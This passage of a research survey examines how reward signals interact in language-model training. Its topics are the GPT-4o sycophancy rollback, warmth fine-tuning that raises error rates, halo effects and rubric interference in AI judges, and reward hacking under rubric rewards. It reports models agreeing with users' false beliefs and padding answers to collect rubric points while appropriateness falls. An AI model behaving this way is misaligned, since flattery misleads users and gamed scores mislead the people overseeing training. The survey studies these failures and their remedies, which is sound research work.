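Before the release, the results of OpenAI's standard tests generally looked good. OpenAI also ran an A/B test, and the small number of users who tried the new model seemed to like it. Its A/B tests typically include thumbs ratings, so this one probably relied partly on the same signal as the reward added in the update.

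Some expert testers said that the model's behavior felt slightly off, and some worried about its tone and style, but they didn't explicitly flag sycophancy. OpenAI had discussed the risk for some time and was researching related problems such as emotional reliance, but that research wasn't yet part of the release process. The company released the update because users had responded positively, and later called this "the wrong call".

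The rollout began on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. By Sunday it was clear that the model wasn't behaving as intended, and late that night OpenAI changed its system prompt, the instructions the model receives with every conversation. On Monday, April 28, OpenAI began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

The incident is good evidence that a model can pass a large developer's tests while a trait outside those tests gets much worse. Rubrics that omit part of what makes an answer good carry the same risk. The incident is weaker evidence that the approval reward was the cause, because OpenAI changed several things at once and published no results for a version without that reward. The rollback reversed all the changes together, so the recovery doesn't identify the cause either.

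### One approval weight, varied by itself

A Meta experiment isolates the effect of an approval reward better than the GPT-4o update does. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model to predict whether a user would give a reply a heart emoji, which happens to about 0.1% of replies. They then trained three versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, changing only the weight on the heart reward and keeping the weights on helpfulness and safety at 0.7 and 0.3. Each version answered at least a million prompts from real users.

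| Weight on hearts | Change in heart reactions | Helpfulness score | Safety violations | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 1.53 | 11.4% | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | 1.46 | 12.8% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | 1.28 | 12.7% | 2.8% |

Users gave more hearts to the versions with lower helpfulness scores. Cross-talk also affected how the model used farewells, which had no score of their own. People often use a heart to close a conversation, and replies containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to receive one. The most heavily optimized version sometimes said goodbye at every turn. Both versions trained on hearts asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline.

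The fall in helpfulness is harder to explain. Han and colleagues found that the heart and helpfulness scores were positively correlated, so under the covariance law, rewarding one should raise the other. They attribute the fall to a fixed optimization budget. This fits the weights, since helpfulness kept the same weight but its share of the total dropped from 70% to 54%. The law also doesn't strictly apply here, because each reward had its own set of prompts.

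The published results don't include a measure of sycophancy. But the heart model was poor at distinguishing factual replies from non-factual ones, so it would have done little to prevent false replies that agree with the user.

### Models trained to sound warm

Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) ran a controlled experiment on a related trait, warmth, in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*. They used supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example replies. Their results show that training for warmth can make a model less accurate and more sycophantic, but the experiment did not test adding a separate warmth reward or changing its weight.

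The researchers took 1,617 conversations between people and ChatGPT and had GPT-4o rewrite the replies to sound warmer without changing their content. They trained five models on the result: Llama-3.1 with 8 and 70 billion parameters, Mistral-Small, Qwen-2.5 with 32 billion, and GPT-4o. The models then answered questions on four subjects, and their error rates rose on all of them:

| Test | Subject | Rise in error rate (points) |
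|---|---|---|
| MedQA | Medical knowledge | 8.6 |
| TruthfulQA | Common falsehoods | 8.4 |
| Disinfo | Conspiracy theories and disinformation | 5.4 |
| TriviaQA | General facts | 4.9 |

The average rise in error rate was 7.43 percentage points, after adjustment for differences between models and tests. The original models' error rates ranged from 4% to 35%. The gap between warm and original models widened to 11 points when the user stated a false belief, and to 11.9 points when the user expressed sadness. In one example, a warm model comforted a sad user and agreed that the Earth was flat.

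Scores on standard tests of broad knowledge and mathematics hardly changed, except that the smallest model dropped 8.6 points on the knowledge test. A developer relying on those tests would have missed most of the damage.

To check whether fine-tuning itself was responsible, Ibrahim and colleagues trained Qwen, the larger Llama and GPT-4o on the same conversations with cold replies, which were direct, concise and emotionally neutral. The cold models' error rates ranged from 3 points above the originals' to 13 points below, and were consistently lower than the warm models'. An earlier version of the study, *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025), explains that the researchers made the cold replies by removing the warmth from the warm ones, so any factual mistakes introduced when making the warm replies would probably appear in both sets. But the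 cold replies also focused more on information, which could improve accuracy, so the comparison may overstate how much warmth reduces it.

Asking models in a system prompt to be warm had similar but smaller and less consistent effects. This makes it less likely that fine-tuning explains the whole result.

### Warmth or unsuitable training data

Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026), in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*, attribute much of the damage to the conversations used for training. They rebuilt the dataset at about ten times its original size and also trained models on the original replies with no change of tone, a comparison the first study lacked. The table averages their scores for three models with about 8 billion parameters each. MASK honesty measures whether a model still states what it believes when a prompt pressures it to say otherwise.

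| Test | Before fine-tuning | Original replies | Warm replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | 76.3% | 69.3% | 70.7% |
| TriviaQA | 56.3% | 49.3% | 49.7% |
| MedQA | 64.3% | 59.3% | 59.0% |
| MASK honesty | 49.7% | 46.3% | 54.7% |

On average, the warm models did about as well as the models trained on the original replies, or better. This is a serious objection, but the two studies are hard to compare. Shi and colleagues used multiple-choice versions of TruthfulQA and MedQA, while Ibrahim and colleagues let the models answer freely, which gives a warm model more opportunity to soften or avoid a correction. The larger dataset and higher learning rate may also have caused more general damage, hiding any smaller effect of tone. The sycophancy test in the newer study could detect little harm because all three models already gave the agreeable answer more than 93% of the time.

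A second experiment by Shi and colleagues suggests that tone still matters. They trained the same models on a smaller dataset that matched the tests more closely. Average honesty on MASK fell from 50% to 35% when every training reply was warm, but was 52% when the tone suited the subject. The replies whose tone suited the subject included firm corrections of users' mistakes, so warmth wasn't the only difference.

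They also ran a small reinforcement-learning experiment, which comes closer to testing warmth as a sub-reward. They trained Qwen2.5-7B mainly on an AI judge's empathy scores, with smaller terms for length and overall quality. The model's score on a counseling test rose from 3.59 to 3.92 out of 5, while its accuracy on TriviaQA fell from 35% to 29% and its honesty on MASK fell from 26% to 20%. They did only one run and didn't compare it with an emotionally neutral reward, so their own objection to the warmth study applies here too. The drop in honesty was only seven or eight answers.

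*Low-Agreeableness Persona Conditioning for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning* (Cheung and Yang, 2026) found that warm models were also easier to trick into producing harmful content. Ibrahim and colleagues, however, had found similar refusal rates in warm and original models. Cheung and Yang reduced the problem by making the users in the training conversations less agreeable and pairing them with warm, calming replies, so at least some of the harm depends on which conversations a developer uses to teach warmth.

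### Giving sycophancy its own score

After the rollback, OpenAI began adding sycophancy tests to its release process. It committed to blocking launches over problems with behavior, including personality and deception, even if A/B tests looked good. It also planned to give expert testers' impressions more weight, let some volunteers try models before release, and judge feedback more by users' long-term satisfaction.

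The *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that OpenAI also changed its training. The company scored replies for sycophancy and used the score as a reward signal when training GPT-5, so sycophancy now had its own sub-reward.

Shapira and colleagues derive the smallest correction of this kind. If A is 1 when a reply endorses a user's false belief and 0 otherwise, the corrected reward is

$$r' = r - \lambda A.$$

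The penalty λ is just large enough to stop agreement from rising above the starting model's rate, and it is zero if ordinary training wouldn't raise agreement. The resulting policy is the closest in KL divergence to the one ordinary training would produce, among all policies that meet this limit. The method needs a reliable way to detect agreement, which is difficult because a reply can endorse a belief through what it emphasizes or leaves out. A policy may also learn to exploit the detector's mistakes.

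On OpenAI's sycophancy test, where lower is better, GPT-4o scored 0.145, the faster GPT-5 model 0.052 and the reasoning model 0.040. In early tests with real users, the faster model gave sycophantic replies 69% less often than GPT-4o to free users and 75% less often to paying users. OpenAI doesn't say whether it used the same scorer in these tests as in training. The effects of the sycophancy reward on sycophancy, warmth and accuracy remain unknown, because GPT-5 also differs from GPT-4o in many other ways and there is no version trained without the reward to compare it with.

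## Language-model judges that score several criteria at once

A separate reward for sycophancy, like the one OpenAI added for GPT-5, works as intended only if the scorer can tell sycophancy apart from warmth, length and everything else in a reply. Developers often use a judge for this scoring, a language model that reads a response and a rubric (a list of written criteria) and gives a verdict on each criterion. Researchers can test a judge for cross-talk between criteria without training a policy, by keeping the response fixed and changing only how the judge scores it, so that any change in the verdicts comes from the measurement.

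### The halo effect

Thorndike (1920), in *A Constant Error in Psychological Ratings*, described the halo effect in people rating others. He found the raters "unable to treat an individual as a compound of separate qualities". They tended to think of a person as generally good or inferior, and that feeling influenced their marks for particular qualities.

Real quality also links scores, so the close agreement between helpfulness and correctness in HelpSteer2 doesn't prove a halo effect.

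AI judges' scores on different criteria can be just as closely correlated. In *When Judgment Becomes Noise* (2025), Feuer, Tseng and colleagues examined judges on Arena-Hard Auto, a benchmark that ranks chat models, and found correlations above 0.93 for most criteria. In *Style Outweighs Substance* (2024), judges gave an overall preference and a preference on each of five criteria, and the style score correlated perfectly with the overall score. Stronger chat models probably write answers that are better in most respects, so neither result shows how much of the correlation is due to a halo effect.

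Responses that are good in one way and bad in another make a better test. *Multi-Crit* (2025) includes pairs of answers about images where people preferred different answers on different criteria. OpenAI's o4-mini, one of the best judges in the study, matched people on 69.7% of single criteria for open-ended questions, but got both verdicts right in only 43.1% of the conflicts. If its errors were independent, that figure would be about 49%, so ordinary mistakes explain most of the low score. On reasoning problems, it got both right in 65.8% of conflicts, almost exactly what independent errors would give. This suggests a modest halo effect at most, although the conflicting cases may be harder or easier than the rest.

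### Twelve judges and 977 essays

Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, tried to control statistically for the essays' real quality, and pre-registered the hypotheses and main analyses before collecting the data. Twelve language models scored 977 practice essays for ENEM, Brazil's national secondary-school exam, three times each. A judge gave an essay five marks in a single request, one for each of the exam's official competencies.

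The analysis uses a many-facet Rasch model, which predicts each mark from the quality of the essay, the severity of the judge and the difficulty of the competency. For essay n, judge j, competency d and repetition r, the log-odds of a mark in category k instead of the one below are

$$\log\frac{P_k}{P_{k-1}} = \theta_n - \alpha_j - \delta_d - \rho_r - \tau_k.$$

Here θ is the essay's quality, α the judge's severity, δ the competency's difficulty, ρ an adjustment for the repetition and τ the difficulty of reaching category k. The standardized residual is the actual mark minus the predicted mark, divided by the model's predicted spread. If a judge marks an essay higher than predicted on both grammar and argument, both residuals are positive. Residual halo is the average correlation between residuals over all pairs of competencies.

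The judges' residual halo averaged 0.264 and ranged from 0.15 to 0.49. Their raw correlations were much higher, from 0.48 to 0.79, because essays that are good in one way really tend to be good in others.

Sunkavalli first compared the judges with trained human raters who had scored two sets of English essays. The humans' residual halo was between 0.00 and 0.07 on one set and 0.26 on the other, so the judges seemed to be at or above the human range. But the essays, languages and rubrics all differed. Sunkavalli therefore had the judges score the English essays on the same traits as the humans, and calculated everyone's residuals with one model per set:

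| Essay set | AI judges, median | AI judges, range | Two human raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set 7 | 0.19 | 0.07–0.36 | 0.36 and 0.47 |
| Set 8 | 0.37 | 0.27–0.58 | 0.53 and 0.59 |

This reversed the result, and no judge showed a stronger halo effect than the more halo-prone human on either set. Sunkavalli treats the second comparison as replacing the first, but considers the question unresolved because the second was not pre-registered.

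The human figures rose from 0.00–0.26 to 0.36–0.59 only because the new calculation included the AI judges. The likely reason is that the formula gives each essay a single quality θ, which the AI judges' marks largely determine when they outnumber the humans. A human who honestly disagrees with the AI judges about an essay will then have residuals that all have the same sign, which counts as halo. But if all the judges overrate a fluent essay on every competency, the excess is counted as real quality instead of halo. The average of 0.264 could therefore be too high or too low.

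In a further test that didn't rely on comparison with humans, six of the cheaper judges rescored 125 of the Brazilian essays, with a separate request for each competency. Their median residual halo fell from 0.31 to 0.16, with drops for five of the six, so part of the link between marks came from asking for all five at once. Judges that reason before scoring may behave differently, because the 100-token limit on answers left these judges no room to do so.

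### When the rest of the list changes a verdict

*Mitigating Rubric Interference in LLM Judges via On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026), from researchers at Peking University and Tencent, describes a more general form of cross-talk called rubric interference, in which the verdict on one criterion changes with the other criteria in the same request. The researchers had judges score each response one criterion at a time and then on up to ten criteria together. They used medical conversations from HealthBench, with criteria that a judge marks as met or not met, and scientific answers from ResearchQA, scored from 0 to 4. The table shows how often the two methods gave the same verdict, before and after the training described below.

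| Judge | HealthBench, before | HealthBench, after | ResearchQA, before | ResearchQA, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 73.3% | 83.0% | 71.1% | 85.3% |
| Qwen3-8B | 81.9% | 87.4% | 77.4% | 91.4% |
| Qwen3-14B | 87.4% | 90.3% | 76.8% | 90.0% |
| Qwen3-32B | 88.7% | 88.1% | 72.0% | 88.0% |

Before training, Qwen3-32B gave the same verdict on every criterion for only 36% of HealthBench responses. A low figure is expected even with 88.7% agreement for individual verdicts, because if ten verdicts each had an independent 88.7% chance of staying the same, all ten would do so only 30% of the time. Random variation explains little of the interference, because the judges gave the same verdict at least 98% of the time when the researchers repeated a request with a different random seed.

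Longer lists of criteria caused larger shifts in scores. On ResearchQA, Qwen3-32B's scores moved by an average of 0.20 points with two criteria in the request and 0.36 with eight. The order of the criteria also affected the scores, as did irrelevant criteria from other conversations.

Interference between criteria can push scores apart, whereas a halo effect would pull them together. In one example, Qwen3-14B scored a short answer about business ethics. It gave 3 for comprehension, 3 for factuality and 4 for readability when it scored each criterion separately, but 4, 2 and 4 when it scored them together. The total stayed at 10, so a developer who checked only the total would have missed the change.

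To reduce interference, the researchers used self-distillation, in which a model learns from its own behavior under easier conditions. The judge evaluates all the criteria in one text, which software splits by criterion. A slowly updated copy of the judge reads each passage with only that criterion in the prompt. Training moves the judge's word probabilities toward the copy's, while a second term in the loss preserves the evaluation's format. The researchers also shuffled the criteria and sometimes added irrelevant ones.

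After this training, the average shift in Qwen3-8B's scores stayed at about 0.08 points whether the request had two criteria or eight. The benefit also carried over to other data, with training on ResearchQA raising Qwen3-14B's consistency on a general instruction-following test from 72.2% to 82.0%. Gains were much smaller when the judge reasoned at length before answering, because the software couldn't separate the reasoning about each criterion as cleanly.

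Greater consistency doesn't guarantee better verdicts, though. Before training, Qwen3-8B agreed with GPT-4.1 on 77.3% of HealthBench verdicts when it scored criteria together and 72.9% when it scored them separately. Training it to imitate its separate verdicts lowered the joint figure to 73.1%. The three other judges' joint verdicts agreed with GPT-4.1 slightly more after training. GPT-4.1 can be wrong too, but Qwen3-8B's drop fits the researchers' warning that related criteria sometimes provide useful context.

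### The price of separate requests

Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) compared the two methods in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, using newer judges and human labels. GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash each judged about 5,000 combinations of a response and a criterion, from seven benchmarks. The accuracy column shows how many percentage points accuracy changed when a judge read the whole rubric at once. The last column shows how many verdicts changed when the researchers repeated the whole-rubric requests for about a tenth of the responses.

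| Judge | Cost, separate requests | Cost, whole rubric | Accuracy change | Verdicts changed between methods | Verdicts changed on rerun |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Luna | $1.84 | $1.01 | +1.5 | 24.3% | 13.8% |
| Gemini | $20.59 | $11.52 | +1.4 | 11.6% | 7.4% |
| DeepSeek | $4.18 | $3.40 | +0.3 | 22.6% | 12.1% |

Judging criteria one at a time took 4.9 times as many requests as judging them together, but cost only 1.2 to 1.8 times as much. Rao and Callison-Burch think this is mostly because the judge writes reasoning and an explanation for every criterion either way.

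More than half of the changed verdicts might have changed on a rerun anyway. On the repeated responses, switching methods changed 3.5 to 10.3 percentage points more verdicts than rerunning did. The two methods ran eight days apart, so updates to the models may account for some of that difference.

The small gains in accuracy for Luna and Gemini came from one benchmark, a collection of essays by English learners. Without it, the changes were −0.5, −0.7 and +1.2 points, all of which could be due to chance. Both judges had marked these essays much lower than the human raters did, and they marked less harshly when they read the whole rubric. The gain may reflect this milder marking rather than better separation between criteria. It was also uneven, as Luna's accuracy rose from 13.2% to 30.6% on syntax but fell from 44.6% to 32.6% on cohesion.

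Accuracy against human labels is also an imperfect test for a halo effect, because if the human raters showed this effect, a judge with the same bias would look more accurate.

Decision models are a much cheaper alternative. They take the whole rubric in one request and return a probability for each permitted answer instead of writing text. One of them, Jev, cost about six cents for the entire test. The language-model judges cost 29 to 325 times as much with separate requests and 16 to 182 times as much with whole rubrics. Jev was significantly more accurate than the judges that used separate requests in four of 27 comparisons and significantly less accurate in another four. The researchers didn't test whether the questions in one request to a decision model affect each other.

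Adding more judges may not remove a leak, because their mistakes overlap. On rubrics with graded levels, the language-model judges repeated 96% of Jev's most confident errors, compared with the 50% expected if their errors were independent. The three judges' median verdict was wrong in the same way on 82 of those 84 errors.

### When a factuality reward pays for style

A judge can also respond to features that no criterion mentions. *From Calculation to Adjudication* (2025) found that judges of mathematical answers tended to favor stronger models' answers even when those answers were wrong. Simple features such as parts of speech could predict 70% to 75% of the verdicts. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) also reports that judges confuse surface features with substance.

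An example with invented numbers shows what such a leak does to training. Let f be 1 if an answer is true and 0 if it is false, and let s be 1 if it is polished and 0 if it is plain. The judge's factuality score includes some credit for polish:

$$\hat f = f + 0.4\,s.$$

A policy gives four equally likely answers, one for each combination of true or false and polished or plain, so truth and polish are uncorrelated. By the covariance law, a small training step on the judge's factuality score raises factuality by 0.25 per unit of step size and polish by 0.10. Training on a perfect judge's score would leave polish unchanged. Although the developer has no style reward, the factuality reward raises polish 40% as much as a style reward of the same weight would.

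The leak matters more once the policy has learned the facts. If all its answers to a question are true, their scores differ only in polish, with polished answers scoring 1.4 and the others 1.0. GRPO normalizes these scores to +1 and −1, which makes the push toward polish about 2.7 times as strong as in the mixed group. The same happens when every answer is false.

A polish score with a weight of −0.4 would cancel the leak, but the developer would first have to measure the leak. Separate requests help if the leak comes from a style criterion elsewhere in the rubric, but not if the polished text itself affects the judge's scores, since the judge reads that text either way. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) describes a further problem, which is that even a judge given only one criterion may apply its own interpretation of it.

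If λ is the size of the leak, which was 0.4 above, the covariance that pushes polish up has two terms:

$$\mathrm{Cov}(\hat f, s) = \mathrm{Cov}(f, s) + \lambda\,\mathrm{Var}(s).$$

Better scoring can remove only the last term. Suppose 40% of the policy's answers are both true and polished, 40% are neither, 10% are only true, and 10% are only polished. Training on the leaky judge's scores then raises polish by 0.25 per unit of step size. Training on a perfect judge's scores still raises it by 0.15, because the policy's true answers are polished more often than its false ones.

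## Training on rubrics: the total rises while some criteria fall

When a judge's verdicts become a training reward, criteria can interfere with each other even if every verdict is correct. Developers increasingly train models this way on open-ended tasks. Each prompt comes with its own rubric, and in RubricHub, a public collection used in much of this research, a medical rubric has about 30 criteria. For criterion k, a judge gives a verdict h of 1 if the answer meets it and 0 if it doesn't. The reward is the weighted share of criteria met:

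$$r = \frac{\sum_k w_k h_k}{\sum_k w_k}.$$

*Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) treats the older practice of checking an answer against a known solution as a rubric with one criterion. With 30 criteria, the reward combines 30 sub-rewards. Yazdani, Souri and colleagues (2026) point out in *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* that very different sets of verdicts can earn the same total.

### Making up for a missed emergency

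Suppose a user describes chest pain that could be a heart attack. The rubric and the two answers below are invented.

| Criterion | Weight | Focused answer | Padded answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tells the user to call an ambulance now | 5 | Met | Not met |
| Names a heart attack as a possible cause | 3 | Met | Met |
| Lists other symptoms to watch for | 4 | Met | Met |
| Describes tests a doctor might run | 3 | Not met | Met |
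| Gives advice on diet and exercise | 2 | Not met | Met |
| Uses clear headings | 3 | Not met | Met |

The focused answer earns 12 of 20 points (0.60), and the padded one earns 15 (0.75). Adding the points gives diet advice the same value whether or not the user calls an ambulance, so the sum fails the first section's test of additive independence.

The first three criteria can be put in one group and the last three in another, with credit for a group only if the answer meets every criterion in it. The focused answer then still scores 0.60, but the padded one drops to 0.40.

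Grouping also changes how much reward each criterion adds during training. Recommending an ambulance always adds 0.25 under the sum, but under grouping it adds 0.60 if the answer meets the other two criteria in its group and nothing otherwise. Naming a heart attack adds 0.15 under the sum. If the policy always lists the symptoms but recommends an ambulance in only 20% of its answers, naming a heart attack adds 0.12 on average under grouping.

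### The same criteria, added or grouped

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) tests this idea on Qwen3-4B, a small open model, using RubricHub's medical prompts. The researchers measured coverage and appropriateness on HealthBench's medical conversations, with DeepSeek-V4-Pro as the judge. Coverage is the score on criteria written for each conversation, which resemble the training rubrics. Appropriateness is the score on criteria that physicians had agreed on and that were never used in training, such as whether an answer states an emergency referral clearly.

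| Training reward | Coverage | Appropriateness |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 26.6 | 54.1 |
| Weighted sum | 32.1 | 26.0 |
| Weighted sum, critical criteria count three times | 32.0 | 25.3 |
| Same criteria in all-or-nothing groups | 33.8 | 34.9 |
| One overall mark for the whole rubric | 34.9 | 36.7 |
| Rewritten groups with failure conditions | 35.0 | 36.8 |

Training on the sum of the criteria scores raised coverage but halved appropriateness. In response to "My baby has a fever", the model wrote 10,890 characters and failed both physician criteria, one of which was not to bury the referral in a long answer. Grouping the criteria, with their wording unchanged, reversed about a third of the drop in appropriateness.

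Tripling the weight of critical criteria didn't help. It would reverse the ranking in the chest-pain example, but in a rubric of 30 equally weighted criteria, it raises one criterion's share of the total weight only from 3% to 9%.

The researchers also measured the incentive before any training, by editing the original model's answers to 300 prompts. Naming a relevant item without discussing it raised the summed reward by 7.3 points out of 100. Deleting the key recommendation lowered it by only 0.9 points, about the same size of change as a harmless paraphrase caused. With grouped criteria, naming an item no longer raised the reward.

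Strict all-or-nothing scoring doesn't seem essential, since giving partial credit to each group worked about as well, as did having the judge read the whole rubric and give one mark. In all of these rewards, no criterion earns points by itself. The model trained on the sum wrote answers about four times as long as the original model's, but length alone doesn't explain the damage, because a version with answers 42% shorter scored only 27.1 for appropriateness.

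None of the rewards in the table brought appropriateness back to its original level, partly because a high score in one group can still offset a low score in another. One of the study's rubrics, for a user with neck and abdominal pain after a car accident, has four groups with weights of 59, 118, 36 and 20. An answer that fails the whole emergency group can still earn 75% of the reward.

Some papers use stricter rules. *CARE* (2026) reduces the entire reward to zero if an answer breaks any criterion written to prevent cheating, and *RUBAS* (2026) gives a whole dimension a penalty score if an answer breaks one of its non-negotiable criteria. But strict rules can leave GRPO with nothing to learn from, because it learns only from differences in reward between answers. When *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* merged each rubric into a single group, all the sampled answers got the same reward on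 about two thirds of prompts.

The harm also depends on the task. On a common test of focus and relevance, training on the sum lowered scores by 28.9 points in medicine, 11.2 in science and 7.1 in dialogue, but raised them by 16.0 in writing. The researchers don't know why writing improved.

### Five dimensions inside one total

In *Intra-Rubric Reward Divergence*, Xia, Xu and Shi (2026) tracked the parts of a rubric during training to find out which scores fall. They trained Qwen3-4B for 600 steps on 6,400 chat prompts from RubricHub, with GPT-4.1 mini as the judge. Because criteria differ from prompt to prompt, they had GPT-5.4 sort them into five dimensions: instruction following, factual reliability, reasoning helpfulness, communication style and safety boundaries.

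The total score kept rising while the score for communication style stagnated. The researchers then isolated the criteria for concise answers and found that scores on these fell steadily. These criteria carry about a third of the weight in communication style, so gains on its other criteria probably hid the decline. On the chat benchmark Arena-Hard, the model improved from 61.8 to a peak of 70.8, then slipped to an average of 67.4 over the last third of training.

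The five scores are correlated, so Xia and colleagues used Cholesky whitening to see what each one adds. The method puts the scores in order and leaves the first as it is, apart from its scale. It uses the first score to predict the second and keeps only what the prediction misses. It then uses the first two to predict the third, and so on. With just two scores, instruction following i and communication style c, both measured from their averages, what is left of style is

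$$u = \frac{c - \beta i}{\tau},$$

where β is the slope of the best straight-line prediction and τ rescales the remainder to a standard deviation of one. The remainders are uncorrelated with each other, but they depend on the order, because an earlier score keeps whatever it shares with later ones.

The remainders for communication style and factual reliability both fell during training, but a remainder can fall without the quality itself getting worse. Suppose an extra point of instruction following predicts half a point of style. If instruction following rises by 0.2 while style stays flat, the style remainder falls by 0.1 before rescaling. The falling conciseness score is better evidence of a real loss. The remainder was still useful for finding examples, which showed the model listing irrelevant or repeated content to meet more criteria.

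### Normalizing each dimension first

Xia and colleagues attribute the divergence to the weights. A dimension's share of the total is the combined weight of its criteria, and the dimensions that rose had much more weight than those that stagnated or fell. The researchers therefore used GDPO's method. They normalized each dimension's scores within the group of answers to a prompt, then averaged the results, giving equal weight to each dimension the rubric covered. The table shows average scores over the last third of training. GPQA Diamond is a set of graduate-level science questions.

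| Training prompts | Test | Original model | Weighted sum | Normalized dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | Arena-Hard | 61.8 | 67.4 | 72.5 |
| Science | ResearchQA | 60.7 | 79.6 | 83.2 |
| Science | GPQA Diamond | 36.4 | 40.7 | 49.7 |
| Medical | HealthBench | 34.6 | 53.8 | 55.7 |

The gain was smallest on medical prompts, where the rubrics already spread their weight most evenly across dimensions. That fits the explanation, though three subject areas provide only limited evidence. Slower learning can't account for the gains, because the total rubric score rose at nearly the same rate with both methods.

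A plain average of the dimension scores, with equal weights and no normalization, gave 64.8 on Arena-Hard, lower than the weighted sum. This was probably because the dimensions with the widest spread of scores dominated the average.

The covariance law shows how far normalization can go. If ρ is the correlation between two dimensions across answers to the same prompt, then a small training step changes dimension d, measured in its own standard deviations, in proportion to

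$$1 + \sum_{j \ne d} \rho_{dj}.$$

Once dimensions are normalized, a dimension no longer falls because it has few criteria or low weights. It still falls if its correlations with the others add up to less than −1, as they would with four others at −0.3 each. Conciseness may be close to this threshold, since most other criteria reward adding something. With normalized dimensions, answers were 13% shorter at the end of training than with the weighted sum, but they still grew by 37% over the last 200 steps.

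Making every part count equally can also amplify noise. Fan, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied judges that give each criterion a continuous confidence score instead of a yes or no, in *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking*. The gap between the average scores of answers that meet a criterion and those that don't varies between criteria, so equal weights give some criteria more influence than others. When the researchers used the true labels to make the gaps equal, the share of answer sets that the total ranked entirely correctly fell from 75.3% to 70.3% on one dataset, partly because dividing by a small gap magnifies errors. Normalizing could also magnify errors in a dimension on which the answers barely differ, because it divides by a small standard deviation.

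### Qualities the rubric leaves out

Normalization can only balance qualities that have a criterion. A quality without one has no weight in the reward, so by the covariance law its change depends only on its covariance with the total.

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, looked for this effect using a strong training judge, so that judging errors would explain less of the result. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on medical rubrics with a judge that agreed with a panel of three frontier models on 92% of criteria. The panel then compared the trained model's answers with the original model's. With the rubric in hand, the panel preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts. Without it, they preferred the original on 78.4%. These are the panel's average ratings without the rubric, on a scale from 1 to 7:

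| Quality | Original model | Trained model | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 | −0.85 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 | −2.91 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 | −1.10 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 | −0.15 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 | −1.02 |

In the rubrics, 90.2% of the weight went to criteria that reward an answer for including particular content, and only 8.6% went to criteria against errors or unwanted content. During training, the share of content criteria that answers met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share they met of the criteria against errors or unwanted content fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. Answers became nearly three times as long. It is much easier to list the facts a good answer should mention than to list every way it could be misleading or bloated.

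The size of the reversal depends partly on how Mahmoud and colleagues instructed the panel. Judges without the rubric were still told to rate conciseness and to score a long list with several errors below a shorter, fully accurate answer. The scale for factual correctness counts false claims, so a longer answer can score lower even if the same proportion of its claims is false. Meeting more criteria was correlated with more false claims but had almost no correlation with the proportion of claims that were false. On HealthBench prompts, the overall rating fell by only 0.24. Each setting also had only one training run, so random variation between runs could have affected the results.

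One remedy is to add the missing criterion to the rubric. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* added a line to every medical rubric requiring the answer to address the question, stay in scope and suit the user. Appropriateness rose from 26.0 to 34.2 with the weighted sum and from 36.8 to 43.1 with the rewritten groups, so grouping and the new criterion seem to fix partly different problems. But the new line requires almost the same thing as the physicians' criteria, so some of the gain comes from training on something close to the test.

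Xia and colleagues tried to capture qualities missing from their five-dimension rubric without naming them. They added the score of a general preference model and placed it last in the whitening order, so that only the part that couldn't be predicted from the rubric scores counted as new. This raised the late Arena-Hard score to 79.6, compared with 78.1 with the preference score but no whitening. But the preference model alone reached 77.1, far above the 67.4 from the rubric alone. Arena-Hard also measures preferences between answers, which probably favors rewards that include a preference model.

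### Dropping criteria or changing their weights

Another method leaves the rubric as written but changes which criteria count at each step. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) remove a random part of each rubric from the reward at every training step. All answers to a prompt face the same remaining criteria, so their rewards stay comparable. The researchers compared this with a form of reweighting that gives more weight to criteria on which the current answers differ. *RuACT* (2026) describes a simple version, which multiplies a criterion's weight by

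$$1 + 2p(1-p),$$

where p is the share of answers that meet it. A criterion that half the answers meet counts 1.5 times as much, while one that all or none of them meet keeps its original weight.

Yang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on medical rubrics with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. They used a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, to check the trained model's answers to HealthBench's hardest prompts. The table gives averages over steps 400 to 600.

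| Training reward | Stronger judge's score | Criteria that only the training judge credited |
|---|---|---|
| Full rubric | 28.2% | 40.4% |
| About 50% of criteria dropped | 30.1% | 37.2% |
| About 60% dropped | 27.7% | 37.8% |
| More weight where answers differ | 27.0% | 42.2% |

On science prompts, dropping half the criteria raised the score from the stronger judge from 50.4% to 57.4%. Peak scores hardly changed, so the benefit came from a smaller decline later in training. Nearly all these results come from single runs. The reweighting was a simplified version of a published method, POW3R, without its smoothing over time.

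Dropout discourages shortcuts that rely on one criterion always being present. For example, a policy might open every answer with a neat summary to satisfy "well organized", but with dropout this earns a reward only on steps that keep that criterion. Duplicate criteria weaken the effect because they are rarely all dropped at once. If three criteria measure the same thing and each has a 50% chance of removal, all three are dropped together only 12.5% of the time. Yang and colleagues therefore also tried dropping similar criteria as a block, which raised the stronger judge's score by another 0.8 to 2.8 points.

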